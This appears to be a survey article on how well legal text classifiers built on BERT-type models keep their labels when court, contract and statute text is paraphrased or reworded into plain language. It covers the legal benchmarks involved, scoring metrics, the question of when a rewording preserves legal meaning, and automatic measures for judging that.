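# Robustness of legal text classifiers to paraphrase and plain-language rewording

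## Legal text classifiers and the formal language they learn from

A legal text classifier is a computer model that assigns a piece of legal writing one or more labels from a fixed list. Given a sentence from a court opinion, it might return "overrules an earlier case" or "does not overrule". Given the facts of a complaint against a state, it might return the articles of a human rights treaty that the state violated. Lawyers, regulators and consumer organisations do a lot of this sorting by hand, so they are interested in models that could do some of it.

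Nearly all legal text classifiers learn from text written by judges, legislators and lawyers, but many of the people they should help use ordinary language when they write. A classifier is robust to paraphrase if its label for a text stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. One kind of paraphrase is plain-language rewording, which puts formal legal text into ordinary words and simpler sentences. Robustness depends a good deal on the classifier's design and training data.

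### From text to label

Most classifiers in this field start from BERT, a language model from Google, or one of the many models related to it. Developers build these classifiers in two stages. In pretraining, they hide some of the words in a very large body of unlabelled text and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the hidden words well. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on labelled examples of one task.

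Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021), in *LexGLUE*, set out the usual recipe for the second stage. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 entries. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers) and passes the vectors through twelve layers, each of which revises every vector in the light of the others. A special marker stands at the front of every input, and its vector after the last layer, h, serves as a summary of the whole text. A final layer then computes one score per label,

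z = Wh + b,

where W and b are numbers that fine-tuning sets. If exactly one label can apply, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If a text can have several labels or none, the classifier puts each score zᵢ separately through the sigmoid function, pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ)), and returns every label whose probability exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5.

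Fine-tuning adjusts W and b along with the 110 million numbers inside BERT. At each step, the training program compares the predicted probabilities with the correct labels for a handful of texts and shifts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The procedure doesn't identify the legal reason for a label, so any feature of the text that predicts the label will reduce the error, whether it is the legal reason or a shortcut, meaning a drafting habit that happens to go with the label.

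### General and legal pretraining

BERT was pretrained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, where legal terms are rare, and its tokenizer's vocabulary reflects this. *Toward Improving Attentive Neural Networks in Legal Text Processing* (2022) gives the example of "rescinded", which BERT's tokenizer breaks into three pieces. A tokenizer with a legal vocabulary keeps "rescind" whole and splits off only the ending.

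Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020), in *LEGAL-BERT*, compared three ways to use BERT on legal text. They fine-tuned it as it is, continued its pretraining on legal text, or pretrained a new model from scratch on legal text with a new vocabulary. Their pretraining data was 12 GB of English legal writing, of which about a third was US contracts, over a quarter was US court cases, and the rest was EU and UK legislation and European court judgments. Both kinds of legal pretraining usually beat plain BERT by small margins, from 0.2 points on sorting EU laws by topic to 2.5 points on predicting which human rights articles a state had violated.

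*When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second model, Custom Legal-BERT, pretrained from scratch on about 3.4 million US court decisions, with a 32,000-token vocabulary built from the same decisions. Later papers often call it CaseLaw-BERT. It scored only slightly higher than a BERT with equally long pretraining at spotting overruling sentences (0.974 against 0.958). The gain was larger on CaseHOLD (0.695 against 0.623), a harder task in which the model chooses which statement of a ruling belongs to a citation.

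The benefit of pretraining on legal text has so far persisted as general models have grown. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach (2026) started from ModernBERT, a newer model with roughly 500 times BERT's pretraining data, and continued its pretraining on US court opinions. This added 2.2 points on sorting Supreme Court opinions by issue and 1.3 on CaseHOLD, but made the model worse at filling in terms from European human rights law. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result, with gains on four of seven legal tasks and losses on the other three.

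So legal pretraining seems to fit a model to one body of legal writing more than to law in general. Rewording may pose a further problem for Custom Legal-BERT and the from-scratch version of LEGAL-BERT, because their pretraining included almost no everyday English apart from what the documents quoted.

### The tasks

Five tasks recur in the research on rewording.

The **Overruling** task is to classify whether a single sentence from US case law nullifies an earlier decision as a precedent. Zheng and colleagues used 2,400 sentences from Casetext, a legal research company. Attorneys picked out the overruling sentences, and Casetext drew the others at random from its case law. One positive example includes the words "disapprove the decisions of the fourth district", and one negative example reports that a vehicle search turned up a syringe in a purse.

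In the human rights violation task, a classifier reads the list of facts from a case at the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) and predicts which articles of the European Convention the state violated. In a variant, it predicts which articles the applicant alleged were violated. The dataset has about 11,000 cases and ten possible articles. In one case, the French Interior Ministry banned a book on the Basque conflict as a threat to public order, and the labels are the right to a fair trial and freedom of expression.

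**Contract provision topics (LEDGAR).** Each input is a paragraph from a contract filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the label is its main topic. The usual version has 80,000 paragraphs and 100 topics. For example, the label is "severability" if the paragraph says that the rest of the agreement stands when a court strikes down one part.

**Unfair terms (UNFAIR-ToS).** Each input is a sentence from an online platform's terms of service, and the labels are eight types of term that may breach EU consumer law. For example, the label "contract by using" applies to a sentence in Tinder's terms that binds users merely because they create an account.

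In statute identification, the input is the facts of a case and the labels are the statutory provisions that apply to them. Much of this work uses Chinese criminal cases. As a hypothetical example, a classifier given an account of someone pocketing a phone from a shop counter should predict the article on theft.

LexGLUE, a benchmark published in 2021, brought several such datasets together in a common format. Its seven tasks include the two ECtHR variants, LEDGAR, UNFAIR-ToS and CaseHOLD. It does not include the overruling sentences.

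### How researchers score a classifier

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of texts that get the right label. Accuracy is misleading when one label is rare, so most legal studies report precision, recall and F1. The table shows an invented example of eight sentences, four of which overrule a precedent. The classifier flags a sentence as overruling when it gives that label a probability above 0.5.

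| Sentence | Overrules? | Predicted probability | Flagged? | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | yes | true positive | 0.01 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | yes | true positive | 0.04 |
| 3 | yes | 0.6 | yes | true positive | 0.16 |
| 4 | yes | 0.3 | no | false negative | 0.49 |
| 5 | no | 0.7 | yes | false positive | 0.49 |
| 6 | no | 0.6 | yes | false positive | 0.36 |
| 7 | no | 0.2 | no | true negative | 0.04 |
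| 8 | no | 0.1 | no | true negative | 0.01 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that deserve the flag, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of overruling sentences that the classifier flags, 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines the two. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)) = 3 / (3 + 1.5) ≈ 0.67.

The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves and is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it does not. Here it is 1.60/8 = 0.20. Lower is better, and a classifier that always answered 0.5 would get 0.25. If the probability for sentence 1 fell from 0.9 to 0.55, precision, recall and F1 would not change, but the Brier score would worsen to about 0.22. *BayesJudge* (2024) uses the Brier score to judge probability forecasts on overruling sentences.

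There are two ways to compute F1 for a task with more than two labels. Micro-F1 pools the counts over all labels, so common labels dominate. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each label and averages the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On UNFAIR-ToS, BERT gets a micro-F1 of 95.6 and a macro-F1 of 81.3. Macro-F1 is more informative here because most of the sentences are harmless and the benchmark counts "no unfair term" as a label of its own, so a classifier that never flagged anything would still have a high micro-F1.

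### Why small fine-tuned classifiers still matter

General-purpose language models can now assign labels from a written instruction, with no task-specific training, so one could reasonably ask whether the robustness of a 110-million-parameter classifier is still worth studying.

The broadest comparison on contracts is that of Singh, Karaca and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Customized vs. Generalist Transformer-based Models for Legal Contract Classification*. It covers 13 models with legal pretraining and 9 general ones, all fine-tuned, on LEDGAR, UNFAIR-ToS and a third task that identifies the duties, permissions and prohibitions in leases. A selection of the macro-F1 scores:

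| Model | Pretraining | Parameters | Unfair terms | Provision topics | Lease duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | general | 110 million | 81.3 | 81.8 | 75.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | general | 355 million | 81.6 | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| Mistral | general | 7 billion | 80.7 | 79.2 | 71.2 |
| Legal-BERT | legal | 110 million | 82.2 | 82.5 | 78.0 |
| Contracts-BERT | legal | 110 million | 83.4 | 82.2 | 77.7 |
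| SaulLM | legal | 7 billion | 81.0 | 79.4 | 72.7 |

The table in Singh and colleagues' paper supports the claim that a small legal model can perform about as well as models three to sixty times its size, but not their conclusion that legal models consistently outperform general ones. RoBERTa-large does best on provision topics and trails by only a tenth of a point on lease duties, a task on which one of the legal models, PoL-BERT, scores only 15.8. The conditions were also not quite equal. Most scores for general models come from earlier papers, and the 7-billion-parameter models had only three passes through the LEDGAR data, while the small ones had up to twenty.

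All of those models had labelled training data, and the comparison with prompted models that had none is less clear-cut. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested ten open models on ContractNLI, a task of deciding whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. A fine-tuned BERT classifier reached 86.9% accuracy and the best prompted model 81.2%, although the prompted model did better on contradictions, the rarest class. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the published method on 46 test sets from many fields with a commercial model built to return a probability for each option. The commercial model matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46, but on only 4 of the 38 where the published method had been trained on the task's own labels. On the one legal test set, which sorts the sentences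 of legal documents into seven classes, the commercial model scored 52.0 and the published method 77.0.

Some of the evidence for fine-tuning is weaker than it looks. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 89% for a fine-tuned BERT on unfair terms and 58% for the best prompted model, OpenAI's o3-mini. But the dataset built for fine-tuning was half fair and half unfair clauses, while the figures for the prompted models are arithmetically consistent only with the original mix, in which about 11% of clauses are unfair. False alarms lower precision far more when unfair clauses are rare. With the same recall and rate of false alarms on a balanced set, o3-mini would have an F1 of about 88%, close to BERT's.

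Some results point the other way. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), several prompted models, tested on simplified versions of the ECtHR, Supreme Court and CaseHOLD tasks, score above the published figures for fine-tuned BERT variants. The paper offers this comparison only as informal context because the tasks and metrics differ. On the related problem of finding inconsistencies in financial disclosures, *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) reports 61.9% accuracy for a fine-tuned model of 300 million parameters and 61.3% for a prompted GPT-5.4.

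Fine-tuning still seems to improve accuracy where good labels exist, though choosing a small model may not. When Šuppa and Kopčan allowed 500 training labels per task, fine-tuning an open model of 27 billion parameters closed 97% of the gap to the published methods, and fine-tuning small BERT-type models closed 59%. None of the legal comparisons includes the largest general models of late 2026, so fine-tuning's remaining lead may be smaller than these figures suggest.

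The case for small models rests at least as much on cost and confidentiality. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) found that fine-tuned BERT-type models were ten to a hundred times cheaper and faster than prompted large models at similar accuracy, on non-legal tasks such as sorting news by topic. A small model can also run on an office's own machines. Stammbach notes that material public defenders send to a commercial provider could lose its legal privilege.

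### The language of the training text

The contracts, statutes and judgments in these datasets are written in a legal style that differs greatly from everyday English. Garimella, Sancheti and colleagues (2022) measured this difference in *Text Simplification for Legal Domain* by comparing contract clauses from LEDGAR's source with Simple English Wikipedia.

| Measure | Contract clauses | Simple Wikipedia |
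|---|---|---|
| Tokens per text | 129.7 | 18.2 |
| Sentence length | 62.5 | 18.0 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 29.9 | 11.7 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 10.8 | 5.7 |

The first row exaggerates the contrast, because a text in the Wikipedia sample is about one sentence long and a contract clause about two. Sentence length is the fairer comparison, and contract sentences are three and a half times as long. The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, and a value near 30 is more than any realistic amount of schooling. The last row measures how deeply phrases are nested. Simple Wikipedia is deliberately written in simple language, so the gap between contracts and ordinary letters or emails would be somewhat narrower.

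Garimella and colleagues reprint a lease sentence that illustrates the nesting. In about a hundred words, it makes the landlord responsible for necessary repairs, shifts that duty to the tenant where the tenant caused the damage, and then excludes from the tenant's duty anything due to the landlord's gross negligence. A reader has to keep track of all three provisions to work out who pays.

Legal vocabulary also differs from everyday vocabulary. In their LexGLUE paper, Chalkidis and colleagues list words rarely used outside law ("novation", "promissory estoppel"), old forms such as "herein", and borrowings such as "certiorari". They also list ordinary words with a special legal sense. An "executed" contract is one that the parties have signed, and a "party" is a person or company with a role in the agreement. Such words are hard to reword because a paraphraser who takes them in their everyday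 sense changes the text's legal meaning without noticing.

### What a held-out test set cannot show

Researchers normally test a classifier on held-out examples, texts from the same collection that they kept out of training. Because these texts share the collection's wording, the test can detect a model that has memorised its training data but not one that depends on that wording.

Judges tend to be explicit when they overrule, and for the overruling task Zheng and colleagues point to recurring keywords such as "overrule", "disapprove" and "explicitly reject". One classifier could respond to these keywords while another responds to the proposition that an earlier decision no longer binds anyone. Their labels would differ only where the keywords or the proposition occurred without the other, which is rare in sentences from the same courts. Both classifiers would therefore get nearly the same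 score. A larger test set from the same source would make that score more precise but still not distinguish between them.

Casetext made this worse by sampling its negative examples at random from case law. Most sentences sampled this way are about something unrelated, like the syringe in the purse. They rarely include near misses such as "we decline to overrule," which contain the keyword without the legal effect.

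In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Baseline*, Clavié and Alphonsus (2021) trained support vector machines, an older type of model, on the words and short word sequences in each text. Such a model adds up a learned weight for each word or sequence, so a synonym that never occurred in training contributes nothing. On the overruling task it reached an F1 of 94.9, compared with 95.8 for BERT and 97.4 for Custom Legal-BERT. On the unfair terms task it scored 79.3, higher than both. Since a model that cannot recognise paraphrases can score around 95 on the overruling task, BERT's score alone is not evidence that it can recognise them, although this does not prove that BERT relies on the same words.

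LexGLUE splits most of its datasets by date rather than at random. The ECtHR training cases, for instance, run from 2001 to 2016, and the test cases from 2017 to 2019. This tests whether a classifier can handle new disputes and gradual change in the law. But the same court wrote up the facts in both sets, in much the same style, and LEDGAR's later contracts come from the same kind of corporate filing as its earlier ones. Neither the training sets nor the test sets include lay text, meaning text originally written by people without legal training.

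A test can separate the two imagined classifiers only if it rewords sentences without changing their legal meaning, for example by replacing "we overrule" with "nobody can rely on that case any more". Later experiments found that scores fall on reworded court text, but a lower score counts against the classifier only if the original label is still correct for the new sentence.

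## When a rewording keeps the legal meaning

Whether a sentence keeps its label after rewording depends partly on the rewriter's goal. Researchers use "paraphrase" for at least five kinds of text, only two of which are meant to keep all of the original's content.

### Five kinds of text called paraphrase

A same-register paraphrase replaces formal legal wording with other formal legal wording, for example by changing "notice shall be in writing" to "all notices are to take written form". Testing with these paraphrases can show that a classifier depends on particular words, but not that it fails on ordinary English.

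A plain-language rewording also aims to keep the full legal content, but in everyday language. Plain-language organisations use the term more loosely. Their standard definition, given in *Clear, easy, plain, and simple as keywords for text simplification*, is that a text is in plain language if its intended audience can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. A leaflet for tenants could meet that definition and still leave out every rule that binds only landlords.

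Some simplifications drop detail on purpose, most clearly Easy-to-Read, a style developed for people with intellectual disabilities. Zimina-Poirot (2025) compares official texts with their Easy-to-Read versions in *Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language* and finds that the rewritten texts serve quite different purposes from the originals. Zimina-Poirot also reports that AI writing assistants can greatly simplify legal texts but fail to take the legal implications into account.

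A summary contains only the main points of a longer text, for example by reducing forty paragraphs of case facts to one. The original label may still apply if the summary includes the facts the label depends on.

Text written by laypeople has no formal original to compare it with. When a tenant writes to an advice service that "my landlord won't give me my deposit back", someone has to work out the correct label from scratch.

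### Similarity, legal equivalence and label preservation

Two texts are legally equivalent when they create the same rights, duties, powers and outcomes. This is a stricter standard than semantic similarity, which is closeness in general meaning and comes in degrees. Two texts can therefore be very similar without being legally equivalent. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the everyday synonyms "automobile" and "vehicle". Under Quebec law, an automobile is moved by mechanical force, while a vehicle may be moved by mechanical or human force. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile, so an insurer that replaced "automobile" with "vehicle" in a policy might have to cover bicycles.

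A classifier test requires label preservation, which means that the correct label is the same for the reworded text as for the original. Some invented examples show how label preservation can differ from legal equivalence.

| Original | Reworded | Legally equivalent? | Task | Label kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The borrower shall repay within 30 days" | "… within 60 days" | no | contract provision topic | yes |
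| "The tenant must repaint the hall" | "The tenant may repaint the hall" | no | lease duties and permissions | no |
| "We overrule *Smith*" | "We distinguish *Smith*" | no | overruling | no |
| "We overrule *Smith*" | "*Smith* is no longer good law" | yes | overruling | yes |

The changed deadline matters a great deal to the borrower, but the paragraph is still about repayment. In the third row, "distinguish" means that the court only explains why the earlier case doesn't govern the present facts, and leaves it standing as a precedent. A paraphraser without legal training could easily mistake the word for a synonym, since the court declines to apply the earlier case in both sentences.

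The relation between the two properties is simple if a label depends only on legal effects. Write e(x) for the legal effects of a text x, and g for the rule that assigns labels to effects, so that the correct label is

y(x) = g(e(x)).

Two texts with the same legal effect, e(x) = e(x′), always have the same label, y(x) = y(x′). But texts with the same label can differ in legal effect, because g maps many different effects to one label. How much a rewriter can change without changing the label therefore depends on the task, from very little when labels mark duties or permissions to a lot when they mark topics.

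Some labels don't fit this scheme. In the human rights violation task, the label records what the court decided on the full file. If a rewording leaves out that the applicant waited nine years for a trial, the label stays the same, but nobody could reach the court's decision from the new text. A classifier that now predicts "no violation" is arguably right about the text it was given.

### One clause, four rewordings

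The following lease clause is invented:

> The Tenant shall indemnify the Landlord against loss caused by damage to the Premises, provided that the Landlord gives written notice within 30 days of discovering the damage, save for fair wear and tear.

Here are four attempts to reword it.

- Formal: "The Lessee is obliged to indemnify the Lessor against any loss arising from damage to the Premises, on condition that the Lessor notifies the Lessee in writing within 30 days of discovering such damage, fair wear and tear excepted."
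- Plain: "If the premises are damaged, you must pay us for any loss this causes. You only have to pay if we tell you about the damage in writing within 30 days of finding it. You do not have to pay for fair wear and tear."
- Short: "The tenant must pay for damage to the premises, except fair wear and tear."
- Softened: the original clause with "should" in place of "shall".

| Test | Formal | Plain | Short | Softened |
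|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty or permission | duty | duty | duty | unclear |
| Condition (notice in 30 days) | kept | kept | lost | kept |
| Exception (wear and tear) | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Parties | kept, if the new names run through the whole lease | kept, if the lease explains "you" and "us" | landlord only implied | kept |
| Terms of art | kept | "indemnify" replaced | "indemnify" replaced, "loss" narrowed to "damage" | kept |

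The short version is the easiest to read but changes the legal meaning the most. A landlord who waits a year before mentioning the damage can still claim under the short version but not under the original. The short version also seems to release the tenant from liability for indirect losses, such as rent the landlord loses during repairs.

The plain version passes every test except perhaps the last. Lawyers disagree about whether "indemnify" covers the landlord's own losses or only third parties' claims against the landlord. "Pay us for any loss" covers the landlord's own losses, so the two versions are equivalent only if a court would have read the original that way too.

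All four versions would probably keep a topic label such as "indemnification". The softened version is unusable for a classifier that sorts lease sentences into duties and permissions, because its correct label is uncertain. The short version would be fine for that classifier but not for ContractNLI, where the task is to decide whether a contract supports a given statement. The original supports the statement "a landlord who gives notice after 60 days has no claim", but the short version doesn't.

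### "Shall" and "should" in the US federal rules

*Must, Should, Shall* (Gensler, 2010) is a history of how "shall" became "should" in Rule 56 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, written by a member of the committee that made the change. The rule lets a judge decide a case without a trial if there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. From 1938 it provided that such a judgment "shall" be rendered. In the 2000s the committee rewrote all the civil rules in modern language, under strict instructions not to change their meaning, and checked its drafts for accidental changes in five rounds before publication.

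The committee's style guide excluded "shall" because drafters had used it in many senses. The rules contained nearly 500 instances, and 375 of them became "must". In Rule 56, however, the committee thought "must" was too rigid, since some Supreme Court decisions suggested that judges could refuse a judgment even when the conditions were met. It thought "may" was too weak and settled on "should", which took effect in December 2007.

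Critics called this a mistranslation. In *Should Summary Judgment be Granted?*, Shannon (2008) argued that "shall" could not plausibly mean "should" and that judges ought not to have the discretion the new word gave them. The committee went back to "shall" in the 2010 amendments because, according to its official note (reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 56*), removing the word had created an "unacceptable risk of changing the summary-judgment standard".

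Rule 56 was one of the hardest cases in the project, and most of the 500 replacements caused no such trouble. But the old word left open how much discretion judges had, and any clearer word would have settled how much they had. A rewording that removes an ambiguity cannot be fully equivalent to the original.

### Can plain language carry the law?

Lawyers have argued for decades about how common this kind of trouble is. The empirical case for plain language rests largely on the work of Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022), they analysed about 10 million words and found that contracts contain far more rare jargon, passive verbs and centre-embedded clauses than nine other kinds of English. A centre-embedded clause interrupts a sentence partway through, often with a long definition.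 In two experiments with 184 people in total, readers had more difficulty with passages that contained these features.

The researchers then gave the same tasks to more than 100 US lawyers. According to MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese*, laypeople recalled about 38% of a document in legal style and 45 to 50% of a plain version. Lawyers recalled about 45% and just over 50%, so they did roughly as well with legalese as laypeople did with plain English. Another group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts as better written, more likely to win a client's agreement and equally enforceable. In MIT News' report on their earlier work, the researchers also maintain that writers can replace much of the jargon and untangle the embedded clauses without changing the meaning.

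ISO's *Plain language* (2025), the second part of the standard ISO 24495, gives guidelines for all kinds of legal documents, meant to help readers understand them and exercise their rights. The International Plain Language Federation, which supports the standard, holds that plain language is as accurate as traditional drafting when writers use it correctly.

The reading experiments don't test that claim, because the researchers wrote each plain version to have the same content as its original and took their equivalence as given. The enforceability ratings come closer to testing it, but they are lawyers' opinions of passages that no court has ruled on.

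The German experiment in *Comprehensible legal texts* (Hansen, Dirksen and colleagues, 2006) is useful here because the paper prints its rewordings. The team took 30 sentences from decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court and rewrote each one twice, once to about the complexity of a newspaper report and once with as little syntactic embedding as possible. Jurists on the team checked that the legal content stayed the same. Thirty-six laypeople read the sentences on a screen, clicking for each new word, and answered a yes-or-no question about each. They answered most accurately for the newspaper-style versions. They read the simplest versions fastest but understood them no better than the originals.

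One of their examples, about a law that lacked a transitional rule on joint custody, suggests a reason. In the original, the missing rule would have a court examine whether joint custody would be against the child's interests in the case of certain unmarried parents who had separated. The simplest version still mentions a court examination, but without specifying what the court would examine. It ends by stating separately that joint custody could be against the child's interests. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that splitting sentences can break the logical links between them. Jurists had approved this text, so a lawyer's approval doesn't guarantee equivalence either.

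Coshott (2014), in *Living in the Past*, argues that courts have settled the meaning of very little of the wording in a typical legal document. He is answering critics of plain language, who say that courts have spent decades settling what traditional phrases mean, so new wording invites new lawsuits. One research project searched case law for the 1,820 words of a standard US real estate agreement. The meaning of only 15 words had been an important issue in a judgment, and another 24 were doubtful cases. Court rulings also don't always make a phrase clearer. One English judge called "best endeavours" completely uncertain, and an Australian judge's working definition of it depended on what was reasonable in the circumstances.

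Coshott also cites a lease that the finance company's own office manager did not understand, and an Australian insurer that reported less litigation after rewriting its policies. These examples count against the claim that plain language is inherently riskier, but Coshott advocates plain language and chose them, and none compares how often plain and traditional contracts lead to disputes.

The few terms that have a settled meaning can decide a case. In *City Inn (Jersey) v Ten Trinity Square*, an English case that Coshott discusses, a covenant banned building on a piece of land without the consent of "the transferor", where the usual wording is "the transferor and successors in title". Because the extra words were missing, it stopped binding the landowner once the transferor had sold the land that the covenant protected. Someone simplifying the usual wording might well cut "and successors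 in title" as padding.

Ken Adams, who writes manuals on contract drafting, thinks the experiments with lawyers avoided this problem. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, he notes that the one pair of passages he examined contained none of the phrases lawyers most often fight over, such as "indemnify and hold harmless", promises to use certain "efforts", and "time of the essence". He adds that including them would have been difficult because the plain and traditional versions would then arguably have had different meanings. Adams dislikes legalese and regards these phrases as a source of confusion. In practice, a rewriter can keep the disputed terms and simplify everything around them. The plain version of the lease clause does this with "fair wear and tear" but not with "indemnify".

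Another criticism is that simpler words cannot make the law plain because most of the law isn't in the document. A trust deed, for instance, is also governed by statutes and court decisions, some of which apply unless the deed excludes them and some of which apply regardless. According to Coshott, critics such as Jeffrey Barnes and Francis Bennion therefore argue that people without legal training will never fully understand a statute, so there is no need to draft it in plain language. Coshott accepts that readers will still need lawyers, and claims only that plain drafting removes doubt caused by the wording.

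This last criticism matters less for judging equivalence than it does for readers, because the original and the rewording depend on the same background law. The two are equivalent if a court would apply that law to both in the same way. For most sentences it probably would, as long as the rewriter is careful with terms of art, verbs of duty and permission, and the links between clauses.

Following a plain-language standard doesn't guarantee that a rewording keeps the legal meaning. In Adams Drafting's *ISO 24495-2*, Adams quotes the standard's advice that authors should not leave out "any content that readers need to know", which tests a rewording against readers' needs rather than the original's content. He also criticises the standard's suggestion of presenting the same information in different ways for different readers, since the parties may later dispute which version prevails.

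### How automatic measures compare meanings

A legal expert can check a few hundred rewordings by hand. For larger test sets, researchers often use software to score how well each rewording preserves the meaning of the original, and they discard those with low scores.

BERTScore is among the most widely used measures. It compares the vectors that a BERT-type model computes for the tokens of the two texts. The software finds, for each token in the original x, the most similar token in the rewording x′, and averages the similarities:

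R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, x′ⱼ).

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, and |x| is the number of tokens in x. The same calculation from the rewording back to the original gives P, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R). Simpler measures represent each sentence as one vector and take the cosine between the two vectors.

Averaging makes BERTScore insensitive to changes in single words. Suppose a rewording replaces "must" with "may" in a twenty-token sentence, the two words have a similarity of 0.6, and all other tokens match perfectly. Recall and precision are then both (19 + 0.6)/20 = 0.98. In practice, the vectors of the other tokens would also shift slightly, but "must" and "may" appear in such similar contexts that their similarity could well be higher than 0.6.

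Bidirectional entailment uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to estimate the probability that one sentence follows from another. The software runs the model in both directions and keeps the lower probability. If "the tenant must repair the roof and the windows" becomes "the tenant must repair the roof", the new sentence follows from the old one but not the other way round, so a low probability from new to old signals an omission. If the rewording adds something, the probability from old to new is low instead. Dropping a condition can also lower the probability from old to new, because "the tenant must pay" does not follow from "the tenant must pay if the landlord gives notice".

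A third option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to score the pair. The last is to train a metric on a corpus of examples scored by human experts.

### FrJUDGE and JUDGEBERT

Beauchemin and colleagues built such a corpus, FrJUDGE, which pairs 297 passages from Quebec home and car insurance forms with simplified versions by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Five law students scored every pair from 1 to 10 for legal meaning, which the researchers define as how well the new text "conveys the legal details and exceptions and does not misrepresent the law".

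The students first chose a band: accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or entirely wrong (1). They then started from the top of the band and took off one point for each invented fact, omission, contradiction of the original or inconsistent use of terms. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout did not count as an inconsistency, although the researchers say the words differ in law.

The students' marks for legal meaning matched in only 26% of comparisons, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10. That version of alpha treats a 9 and a 10 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 10. In *LEXFLIP*, Baral (2026) recalculated alpha to account for the order of the marks and got 0.325, which is still low. Three students gave an average mark of 7.6, and the other two averaged 4.3. On 63% of the pairs, the highest and lowest marks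 were at least six points apart. People with similar legal training evidently disagree about whether a simplification keeps the legal meaning, at least when they see a clause without the rest of the contract.

Beauchemin and colleagues fine-tuned JUDGEBERT, a French BERT-type model with 112 million parameters, to predict the students' average mark. Its predictions correlated at 0.74 with the real marks on held-out pairs, compared with 0.46 for BERTScore. This comparison favours JUDGEBERT because nearly all the other methods, including BERTScore, used English models on French text.

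The researchers also checked whether each measure gave identical pairs at least 99% of the maximum score and unrelated pairs at most 1%. JUDGEBERT failed both checks. After they added 594 identical and unrelated pairs to the data, it passed both, and its correlation rose to 0.97. But the test set now also included these easy pairs, and BERTScore's correlation on that set rose to 0.94. The 0.97 therefore mainly measures how well JUDGEBERT separates identical sentences from unrelated ones.

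Baral also found that the average mark had a correlation of 0.64 with how much shorter the simplification was than the original, higher than with any of the French-capable similarity or entailment measures he tried. This is probably because omission was the most common error and markers deducted a point for each error. A measure could therefore do well on FrJUDGE by tracking length alone.

### LexFlip

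Baral set out to fix a more basic weakness in the two sanity checks. A measure that only counts shared words can pass both, because an identical pair shares all its words and legal meaning, and an unrelated pair shares almost none of either. Testing whether a measure responds to legal meaning requires pairs in which the legal meaning changes but the words hardly do.

LexFlip, published in September 2026, contains 373 pairs of sentences that differ by one small edit. Baral took the originals from two Quebec statutes, on car insurance and road safety, and used templates to make the edits. In 310 of the pairs, the edit clearly changes who is bound, what is covered or how much. "Doit" (must) becomes "peut" (may), or the reverse; the insured becomes the insurer; a negation disappears; an amount grows tenfold; "all" becomes "certain"; "before" becomes "after". The other 63 pairs contain less clear-cut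 changes, such as "and" to "or". An automatic check removed edits that produced bad grammar, because a measure's score might otherwise reflect the grammar rather than the change in legal meaning. On average, an original and its edited version share 93% of their words, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences together.

Each measure scored every original sentence against itself, against its edited version and against an unrelated sentence from the same statutes. The margin is the share of the measure's working range that the edit uses up:

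margin = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated).

The margin is 1 if a measure gives a reversal of the law the same score as an unrelated sentence, and 0 if the reversal doesn't change the score. For the main version of BERTScore, the margin is (1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) ≈ 0.022.

| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Edited below identical | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
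| Bidirectional entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 93.3% | 0.670 |
| Prompted judge (DeepSeek) | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 86.3% | 0.370 |
| Shared words | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 99.2% | 0.079 |
| Sentence vectors (LaBSE) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 100% | 0.039 |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 100% | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 11.3% | 0.011 |

All seven BERTScore and sentence-vector measures scored the edited sentence below the identical one every time, but their margins were only 0.022 to 0.039, smaller than the margin for a simple count of shared words. Entailment had by far the largest margin, but the old sanity check would have excluded it because the NLI model gave identical pairs an average probability of only 0.78, and just 1.3% of them reached the required 99%.

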